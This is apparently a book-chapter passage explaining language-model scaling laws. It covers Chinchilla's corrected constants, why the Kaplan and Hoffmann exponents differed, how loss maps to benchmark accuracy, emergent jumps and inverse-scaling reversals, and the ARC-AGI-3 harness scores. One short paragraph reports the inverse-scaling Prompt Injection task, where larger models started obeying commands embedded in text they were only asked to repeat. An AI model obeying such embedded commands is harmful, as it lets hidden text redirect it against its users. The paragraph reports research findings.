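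They answered it in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four lengths and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets and tried many sizes within each. Loss fell and then rose as size increased, and the lowest point marked the best size for that budget. Finally, they fitted the formula to all the final losses. From each method, they estimated that as compute increases, parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate.

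This implied that DeepMind's largest model, Gopher, was about four times too big for its compute budget, which was nearly 200 times the largest budget in the valley experiment. So DeepMind used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on over four times as much text. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large test collection, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. Fitting a curve to the earlier results couldn't guarantee that its prediction would hold at this much larger budget.

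But the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published for the formula were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a graph and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
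| Best number of tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla | about 70 | about 20 |

The original fitting software had stopped too early and gave an uncertainty range so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also made the data penalty about 13% too large for a typical dataset. Once Besiroglu and colleagues undid the rounding, the remaining misfit no longer stood out on a graph, but the formula's recommended ratio was still far from the 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla. Even the corrected B has a standard error of more than half its value, so a formula can fit the data closely while its individual constants remain poorly known.

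### Why the two laws disagreed

For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. In the relation N ∝ C^a, where N is the best model size and C is compute, Kaplan's exponent a was 0.73 and Hoffmann's was about 0.50.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the older set-up and corrected it step by step, using over 900 training runs. The table gives their results on one of two datasets. R² is the share of variation that the fitted line accounts for.

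| Set-up, each row adding a correction | Exponent a | R² |
|---|---|---|
| As in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Counting the compute used by the last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Tuning the training settings for each size | 0.497 | 0.997 |

During warm-up, at the start of training, the size of the adjustments to the model's weights gradually rises. Kaplan and colleagues made the warm-up so long that small models reached their best use of compute before it ended. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the problem was how the adjustments shrink later in training, but correcting that only lowered the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57.

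The first line in the table fits best but has the worst exponent. With a thousand times more compute, following it would mean training a model 320 times as large, compared with 31 times for the last line. A close fit can still give a wrong exponent because the errors also changed smoothly with model size. Leaving out the last layer understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest, which changed the line's slope instead of scattering the points. Even an R² of 0.999 does not rule out an error that grows or shrinks steadily with scale.

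Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly with algebra. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song generated artificial training runs from Hoffmann's formula, using Kaplan's range of model sizes and also leaving out the embedding parameters, and got a fitted exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. The true relation only resembled a power law over part of this range.

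They also explained a second disagreement, over how quickly loss falls with compute. Kaplan's loss fell as compute to the power −0.057, while the corrected Chinchilla formula has an exponent of −0.178. Much of the difference comes from subtracting E, the floor at which loss levels off. If L − E is a power law of compute, then L itself is not. The two forms are hard to tell apart when loss is far above the floor, and nobody can observe the floor directly. Its estimate rose from 1.69 to 1.82 when the fitting software was corrected. So although loss is a well-defined quantity, the claim that it follows a power law depends partly on whether researchers subtract a floor and what value they give it.

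### How the law has held up

The formula has also worked for models that its inventors didn't study. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits it to diffusion models, which generate text by a different process, and finds similar exponents, though these models need 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than Chinchilla's rule prescribes. The formula has been less reliable for extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that it fits the full set of original runs well, but that when it is fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones get worse as the gap in compute widens.

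Other researchers had reported that the laws break down in very small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, traced this to poor tuning. They tried many combinations of training settings for each model size and fitted the law to the best results. They saw no law with 4 combinations, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. They fitted the law on models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on a model with 268 million.

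Picking the best of 256 results doesn't by itself create a trend. It guarantees low losses, but it doesn't guarantee that the lowest losses at different sizes will lie on one curve, or that the curve will continue to a larger model. The experiment also shows that the law describes the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute. A badly tuned run can have a much higher loss.

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that it's still unclear why cross-entropy loss should fall as a power law, and tries to find out by splitting the loss into parts and checking which of them scale.

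### What a lawful loss leaves open

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak claim about scaling from a strong one. The weak claim is that loss falls as a power law of compute, which would be false if, for instance, loss stopped falling. The strong claim is that new cognitive abilities appear unpredictably as loss falls. They argue that this claim can't be falsified unless its supporters say in advance which abilities will appear and when. They call the weak claim uninteresting by itself, since people care about loss mainly because of its supposed connection with ability. That seems too harsh, because companies use the power law to decide how to spend their training budgets, but the connection between loss and ability is indeed the main uncertainty.

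The numbers are uncertain partly because they depend on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 500 nats on the same passage. If one tokeniser cuts the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, the losses per token are 2.5 and 2.0. This is why Kaplan and colleagues said that constants such as N_c have no fundamental meaning. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes this problem, but the result still depends on the choice of text. Measured per byte, Chinchilla had a lower loss than Jurassic-1, a larger model from another company, on computer code and most other kinds of text, but a higher loss on mathematics problems and archived chat messages.

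Kaplan and colleagues found encouraging agreement of the kind Regnault looked for in his thermometers. When they tested their models on other texts, such as books and Wikipedia, the losses were higher by a roughly constant amount, so the gaps between models stayed about the same. But all of these models had learned from the same web text, and the agreement doesn't extend to models with different training data.

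Even perfect agreement between texts wouldn't show that equal reductions in loss are equal gains in ability. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.16 and Gopher's is 0.18. The difference is small, but Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU. To judge how much a reduction in loss matters, we need to know how it affects what the model can do.

### From loss to accuracy

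A simple calculation shows one way that loss could turn into a benchmark score. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, adapt it from earlier work on sudden jumps in performance. Suppose a question has one correct answer, which is T tokens long, and the model gives each correct token a probability p, independently of the rest. Let L now stand for the reducible loss per token, so that L = −ln p and p = e^(−L). The model must get every token right, so

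accuracy = p^T = e^(−LT)

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Reducible loss per token, L | Accuracy when T = 20 | Training compute, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 50 |
| 0.05 | 37% | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 82% | 20 million |

The last column uses the corrected exponent of 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 50, times as much compute. Fogelson and colleagues give 90 because they use the original exponent. At the top of the table, accuracy rises by 12 points when the loss falls by 0.1, then by 23 points when the loss falls by another 0.05.

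To see the whole curve, write the reducible loss as a power law of compute, L = kC^(−γ). Then

accuracy = exp(−kT · C^(−γ)) = exp(−kT · e^(−γ ln C))

Accuracy as a function of ln C is a Gompertz curve, a lopsided sigmoid. With little compute, the exponent is a large negative number, so accuracy is close to zero. With a lot of compute, the exponent approaches zero and accuracy approaches 100%. The curve is steepest where LT = 1. Accuracy at that point is 37%, and a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points. After that, the curve flattens more slowly than it rose.

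The length of the answer determines where the S begins. A model with L = 0.2 scores 82% on one-token answers and 2% on 20-token answers, so it could score high on one benchmark and near zero on another, even though both scores come from the same loss. Neither curve represents the model's ability better than the other.

Real tests break the assumptions in several ways. Tokens in an answer are not independent, since a wrong first step in a calculation usually spoils the rest, and once the hard step is right the remaining tokens may be easy. Often more than one wording is correct, so the formula predicts too low a score. Guessing on a multiple-choice test usually scores 25%, but the formula puts the floor at zero. The loss on web text also differs from the loss on the answers to a particular exam.

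Averaging over questions causes another error. Say a test has two questions, with total losses on the correct answers of 0.1 and 3.9. The average is 2, which would mean an accuracy of 14%. The actual chances of success are 90% and 2%, which average 46%. So even an exact average loss on the correct answers can give a badly wrong estimate of the score if we don't know how the loss is spread across questions.

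An S-shaped benchmark curve is weak evidence for this derivation, because almost any score with a floor and a ceiling will trace a rough S if models start near the floor and end near the ceiling. The derivation's more specific predictions, such as the curve's lopsided shape and how it should shift when answers get longer, would test it better.

### The same progress on bounded and unbounded scales

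When LT is small, e^(−LT) is approximately 1 − LT, so the error rate ε is approximately LT. Therefore ε falls as a power law of compute, and log(1/ε) rises in a straight line with log compute. Unlike accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, log(1/ε) has no upper limit.

Fogelson and colleagues use this to ask whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones. They start two developers at compute C₀, which grows by a factor a each year for one and by a larger factor b for the other, where a is greater than 1. They call a score P "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually vanishes:

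P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as the number of years t grows

Any score that never falls as compute grows and has an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. If the score P has no upper limit, then under a mild condition on its growth, the gap between the developers' scores vanishes only if P grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. That is extremely slow, and log(1/ε) grows much faster.

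Suppose the two developers' models have reducible losses of 0.01 and 0.005, and later 0.001 and 0.0001. With 20-token answers, the gap in accuracy shrinks from 8.6 points to 1.8, but the weaker model goes from making about twice as many mistakes as the stronger one to about ten times as many. Another unbounded measure is the number of consecutive steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistakes. If mistakes are independent, a model that errs on 1% of steps can complete about 69, and one that errs on 0.5% can complete about 138.

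The theorem describes scores, so it can't show whether the gap in *ability* is growing or shrinking. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that a scale linear in log compute may be more fundamental, since it would explain why benchmarks follow sigmoids, but they accept that the right scale depends on what the user values. The difference between 98% and 99.8% may matter little to someone who checks every answer, but it will matter a great deal to someone who needs a thousand steps in a row to succeed.

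### Predicting task scores in two steps

Developers can avoid some of these problems when forecasting a benchmark score by measuring loss on the benchmark itself. They first use small models to predict how loss on the correct answers will fall as model size and data increase, then fit a second curve that converts this loss into accuracy. Meta used a version of this method for Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the team behind the OLMo family of open models used another. OLMo's version relies on a "ladder" of small models that takes about 1% of the target model's compute, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

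The second step is harder. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trace how a multiple-choice question is scored. The model gives the correct choice some probability among all the text it could produce. The evaluator divides this by the total probability of the available choices and marks the answer right if the correct choice has the largest share. The score therefore also depends on how much probability the model gives each wrong choice.

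| Probability given to | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Most tempting wrong choice | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Each of the other two | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Correct choice's share of the total | 44% | 36% |
| Mark | right | wrong |

Two models can both give the correct choice a probability of 0.04, and so have the same loss on it (−ln 0.04, or about 3.2), but only one answers correctly if the other gives a wrong choice more probability. As models grow, they may give more probability to tempting wrong answers as well as to right ones, so forecasting accuracy requires predicting both.

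In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). They found a straight-line relationship between task performance and a simple transformation of the loss in 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, showed no trend, was very noisy or jumped suddenly.

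The 39% figure depends heavily on the tests and on how strictly one defines regularity. One of the tasks has only 103 questions with four choices each, so a model that guesses would often score anywhere from 17% to 33%, and that much noise can hide a real trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho also count S-shaped improvement as irregular because it's hard to extrapolate, although the formula e^(−LT) predicts an S-shape. The figure is best read as a warning that forecasters can't assume a straight line, since most of these tasks didn't follow one.

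Their other results cast more doubt on loss as a general measure of ability. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on computer code. The experimental setup also mattered. Performance on a test of common sense rose and fell with scale in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used more answer choices.

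Within a single set-up, task scores can follow loss very closely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports goodness-of-fit values close to 1 for individual tasks. For ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, the value is about 0.99 whether the loss comes from one collection of web text or another. But a fit this good can still have the wrong slope, as the dispute over Kaplan's exponent showed.

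Lourie, Cho and colleagues defend a narrower form of the connection. They cite experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if their training data are the same, even when their size, architecture and tokeniser differ. This would explain why switching between C4 and RedPajama caused trouble. The finding is also better support for loss than any single smooth curve, because two very different models with equal losses could easily have had different abilities. But like Stevens's matches between light and sound, it only shows when two things are equal, so we can't use it to work out how much more able a model becomes when its loss falls from 2.1 to 2.0.

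## Sudden jumps and reversals in scaling curves

A thermometer in a pot of water over a steady flame rises until it reaches 100 °C, then stops because the water has started to boil. If a thermometer filled with water is slowly warmed from freezing, its reading falls at first, even though the temperature is rising, because water shrinks between 0 and 4 °C. Any thermometer's reading will jump if someone moves it from the shade into the sun.

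A curve of AI scores can break because the models changed, because the score has a threshold or a fault, or because the evaluators changed how they give the test. Researchers can often tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If they score the same answers in a different way and the break disappears, the scoring contributed to it. If they give the same model the same questions under different conditions and the score changes a lot, the conditions matter. A break that remains after both checks probably comes from the models.

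Jumps also depend more on the scale than reversals do. Calling a rise sudden requires at least an interval scale, whereas saying that a larger model scored lower than a smaller one requires only an ordinal scale.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' curve would not predict it. In one example, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to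 50 times as much compute did much better.

The model size at which an ability appeared varied between model families. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 benchmarks, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models with at least twice as many parameters and more compute did not. Better training data may explain the difference.

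Wei and his colleagues recognized that the scoring method might cause some of the jumps. If a long answer has to match the correct one exactly, steady improvement can fail to show up in the score until the model gets everything right. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving while the score was still near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests.

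### Scoring the same answers again

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, derived predictions from this suspicion and tested them. Suppose five models of increasing size get each digit of a five-digit answer right 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
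|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong digits falls in equal steps, but exact-match accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply, as the formula p^T from the previous section implies. A short test makes the rise look even more sudden. With 100 questions, the weakest model would score zero 97% of the time, and the next one would score zero more than a third of the time.

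Schaeffer and his colleagues tested the four publicly available GPT-3 models, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump. The same outputs showed smooth improvement when scored by edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the correct answer.

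They also kept the exact-match score and generated more test questions. All the models turned out to be above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as predicted. This is stronger evidence than the change of metric, because the result can't come from picking a more flattering scale. Relabelling the scores also couldn't have separated two models that both scored zero, so it took more data to show that one was better. Still, four model sizes are few from which to conclude that a curve is smooth.

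For other model families they had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. To find jumps, they used an emergence score, which divides the total rise in performance by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. If five models score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, the total rise is 40 and the typical step is 10, so the emergence score is 4. If they score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 45, the typical step is 1 and the emergence score is 43. If the developer then trains three more models with sizes between the last two, and they score 15, 25 and 35, the typical step becomes 10 and the emergence score drops to 4.3. So a jump can also come from a gap in the model sizes that were trained.

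By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a list that Jason Wei had labelled by hand. The metric explanation predicts this pattern, but the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used each metric. If nearly all tasks used those two, nearly all jumps would occur under them whatever the cause.

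Schaeffer and his colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA, whose outputs were available. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is based on the probability the model gives each option. For a question with two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option.

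Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in vision models, where to their knowledge nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly for some cutoffs. They got similar results by requiring a model to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. These experiments show that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump, but not that it did so for any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and his colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming language models can't have emergent abilities.

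### Jumps that survive a change of metric

The explanation works better for exact-match scores than for multiple-choice ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a visible result switches from 0 to 1 when a gradually rising hidden score crosses a single threshold. But a benchmark averages over many questions. If the model crosses the threshold earlier on some questions than on others, the average will rise gradually even though each question has a sharp threshold. The average jumps only if the model crosses the threshold on many questions at about the same scale, which the form of the metric doesn't explain.

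In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) used MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam, to test versions of their models saved during training. They plotted the results against training loss instead of model size. Accuracy improved abruptly once the loss fell below a certain value, and so did the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, both continuous metrics. The jumps in LaMDA disappeared under the Brier score, but these did not, so researchers have to check each task separately. Even a jump on a continuous metric may not mean the model has gained a new ability. The model may only have learned the format of the test, and some jumps fade when all models get the same preparation.

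Chance in training may account for other jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random seed, the number that sets their starting weights and the order of their training data. On addition problems longer than those in training, the results fell into two separate clusters. The clusters remained under a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer, which suggests that exact-match scoring had not caused them. If the share of successful runs rises gradually with model size, a chart with only one run per size could still show a jump.

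*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time. A quirk in one measure is unlikely to appear in the others at the same moment, so this agreement is evidence that the model itself changed, although a change in word length is not in itself a change in ability.

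The exact-match score can also be worth keeping even when it creates the jump. The sum of 1,234 and 5,678 is 6,912. By edit distance, 6,913 and 7,912 are equally good answers, although one is off by 1 and the other by 1,000, and neither is useful to someone balancing accounts. A model could get steadily better at guessing digits without learning to add. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that choosing a metric also means deciding what counts as mastering the task. If a user needs the whole answer to be right, the sudden rise in exact-match accuracy is a real change in how useful the model is, but it is poor evidence that anything sudden happened inside the model.

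### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. Entrants could use GPT-3 to develop their tasks, but the organisers also tested the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so a quirk of GPT-3 was not enough to win. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize and none met the criteria for a higher one.

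The organisers also had people answer a sample of questions from each winning task, and their answers matched the official ones at least 98% of the time. This check was necessary because a true-or-false test with its labels swapped would almost certainly show inverse scaling, as better models would give more correct answers that were marked wrong.

One winning task, NeQA, consisted of ordinary multiple-choice questions with the word "not" inserted. A typical question is what a beagle is *not* a type of, with the options "dog" and "pigeon". Small models scored at about chance. In many model families, models trained with more than about 10²² FLOP scored below chance, because they had learned that beagles are dogs but answered as if the "not" were missing.

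A small calculation shows how this can happen while the model improves in every respect. Suppose a model recognises the association (beagle and dog) on a share d of the questions, and on those it takes account of the "not" with probability n. On the rest it guesses and gets half right. Then

accuracy = (1 − d)/2 + dn

With some made-up values, this gives:

| Model | Recognises the association, d | Takes account of "not", n | Accuracy |
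|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 60% | 10% | 26% |
| Large | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Very large | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Both abilities rise all the way down the table, but accuracy falls and then recovers. As long as n is below one half, learning more associations lowers the score. McKenzie and his colleagues call the easier task, here recognising the association, a distractor task. The score correctly measures how often the model gives the right answer, but it does not measure any single ability, and no relabelling of the accuracies can change that.

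Another winner, Modus Tollens, has a more serious problem with its score. Its questions ask whether conclusions of the form "if P then Q, and not Q, therefore not P" are valid, and the correct answer to all 1,236 is "yes". Most small models scored near 100% and most large ones near 0%. A small model that tends to answer "yes" would get a perfect score without using any logic, so the drop in scores may not reflect a loss of reasoning ability.

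A threshold can't explain the reversal on Prompt Injection, because that task was scored by loss instead of accuracy. The model had to repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any commands they contained. Loss fell until about 10²¹ FLOP as models learned to follow the pattern, then rose as they began to obey the commands.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the eleven tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance now followed a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising again as models grew. Performance on one task, Repetitive Algebra, improved with scale throughout. On the remaining four, larger models still did worse. Extending the downward trends to PaLM's size would therefore have given wrong predictions for most of the tasks.

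The recovery was often small, though. On NeQA even the best model was near chance, and on several tasks the largest PaLM did no better than the smallest. Because PaLM had only four sizes, an upturn can depend on a single model. GPT-4 answered Modus Tollens almost perfectly, but on Memo Trap, where the model must give an unexpected ending to a famous quotation, it scored below every GPT-3 model.

Changing the prompt can also change the direction of a trend. Scores on four tasks were still falling as models grew, but when Wei, Kim and their colleagues put one solved example before each question, three of the curves became U-shaped and the fourth became flat. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, models of every size answered the Modus Tollens task almost perfectly.

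### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning usually helps. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer. Accuracy held up on ordinary arithmetic problems and, for the most part, on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to bring out the effect, so the results show that it exists but not how common it is.

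Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy in models that answer questions about sound, but training can reduce the effect. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an untrained model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer, while a model with standard reinforcement learning gave erratic results. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to 76.5%. A version that also penalised overthinking reached 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. The collapse therefore reflected how the developers had trained the model, not a general limit on reasoning.

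### One model with two scores

The largest recent jump on a prominent benchmark coincided with changes to both the model and the test conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games, in March 2026. Players see a grid of coloured cells and must work out the rules and the goal themselves. At release, the best score was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and published two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

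These percentages are not shares of games won. As *VISTA* (2026) sets out the official scoring rule, the score for each completed level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level on their first try. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and a cap keeps the score for a game from exceeding 100%. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

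| Actions needed, relative to the human baseline | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 6 times as many | 0% |
| 5 times as many | 4% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| 1.25 times as many | 64% |
| The same number | 100% |

The score of a model that gradually becomes more efficient will therefore stay at zero for a while and then rise quickly. The foundation squares the ratio to separate near-human play from much less efficient play, but squaring also makes progress look more sudden.

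The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes mostly from the harness, the software through which the model plays. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to choose what to record in its notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the harness's effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize has since tested the same two features on Astra itself, in what it calls the Provider Adapter harness.

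ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort on games that it keeps private.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scores 62.7% under the Standard harness and 98.6% under the Provider Adapter. Under the Standard harness, Astra does worse with a little reasoning than with none, then improves steadily as it reasons more. Under the Provider Adapter, the curve is nearly flat and close to the maximum score. Astra's performance therefore appears to depend strongly on reasoning under the Standard harness and very little under the Provider Adapter.

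The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models from different companies, and it partly measures how well Astra keeps notes for itself. The 99.9% measures how well Astra plays when using the memory features OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to how customers use it. Both scores depend on the memory setup as well as the model. In Regnault's terms, the scores come from different situations, so they aren't two values of one property in the same situation, though the shared name "ARC-AGI-3 score" makes that easy to forget.

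TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW, spread a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. About 55 points of the apparent 92-point gain remain when the harness stays the same, and the other 37 come from changing the harness and the effort setting.

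Even under the minimal interface, the scores of OpenAI's successive models rose sharply, from 0.2% to 0.4%, 7.8% and 62.7%. The scoring rule exaggerates how sudden the rise was, but part of the suddenness seems to come from the models. Once a model worked out the rules of a game, it usually needed about as many actions as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected models to solve games long before they could match human efficiency. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

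A harness can also raise a model's score on one game without helping on others. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game rose from 0% to 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built for such games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for the games and raised Astra's score across the whole private set, so the score with the adapter is a better guide to what the model can do on unfamiliar games.

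### What a break can diagnose

A break on a chart is a reason to look for a cause, but the chart rarely shows what the cause is. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a claimed jump remains when the metric, data subset or prompt changes, and whether anyone can find a mechanism behind it. The same checks would help with gentler breaks, such as the faster growth of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024.

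A break also isn't a sign that the score is bad. The thermometer in boiling water is working properly when its reading stops rising. NeQA exposed a failure to handle the word "not" that a test with a smooth upward curve might have missed.

Smooth curves need these checks just as much. Swapped labels on a true-or-false test could produce a smooth decline in scores, and giving credit for each correct digit could make scores rise smoothly for models that can't add. Researchers are less likely to look for such faults in a smooth curve because nothing seems to need explaining.

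## Benchmark accuracy plotted against training compute

The smoothest curves so far came from experiments in which one team trained every model. A more common chart plots the benchmark scores of models from many companies against their training compute. David Owen fitted S-shaped curves to such a chart in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU. Later researchers have reused the paper's data, its curve and its way of counting compute, though it is now mostly of historical interest because it predates models that reason at length before they answer.

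### One curve for every developer

Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, write the model as

score = γ + (1 − γ) · σ(α + β log C), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

C is training compute, γ is the score a model would get by guessing, and α and β set the position and steepness of the curve. In Owen's best versions, γ was either zero or replaced by a similar offset, and α and β were the same for all model families, so two models with the same compute get the same forecast regardless of who built them.

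On this curve, if γ is zero, the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(score/(1 − score)), rise linearly with log compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates the slope from 809 models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. At that rate, a model that scores 50% would reach 69% with ten times the compute, 83% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times.

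Training compute must be adjusted before it is plotted, because developers often train small models on far more text than Hoffmann's formula recommends. Small models are cheaper to run, but training them this way takes more compute than is needed to reach the same loss. As Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Owen replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would give the same loss according to the formula. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, but by the corrected formula a larger model trained on less text could reach the same loss with about a sixth as much.

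This adjustment is sensible, but it makes the horizontal axis partly theoretical. The axis is entirely theoretical in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), which uses Owen's data to plot MMLU scores against loss but calculates each model's loss from the formula instead of measuring it. An S-shaped fit to these points is therefore weak evidence about how MMLU scores depend on actual loss.

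### Forecasts from models that score near zero

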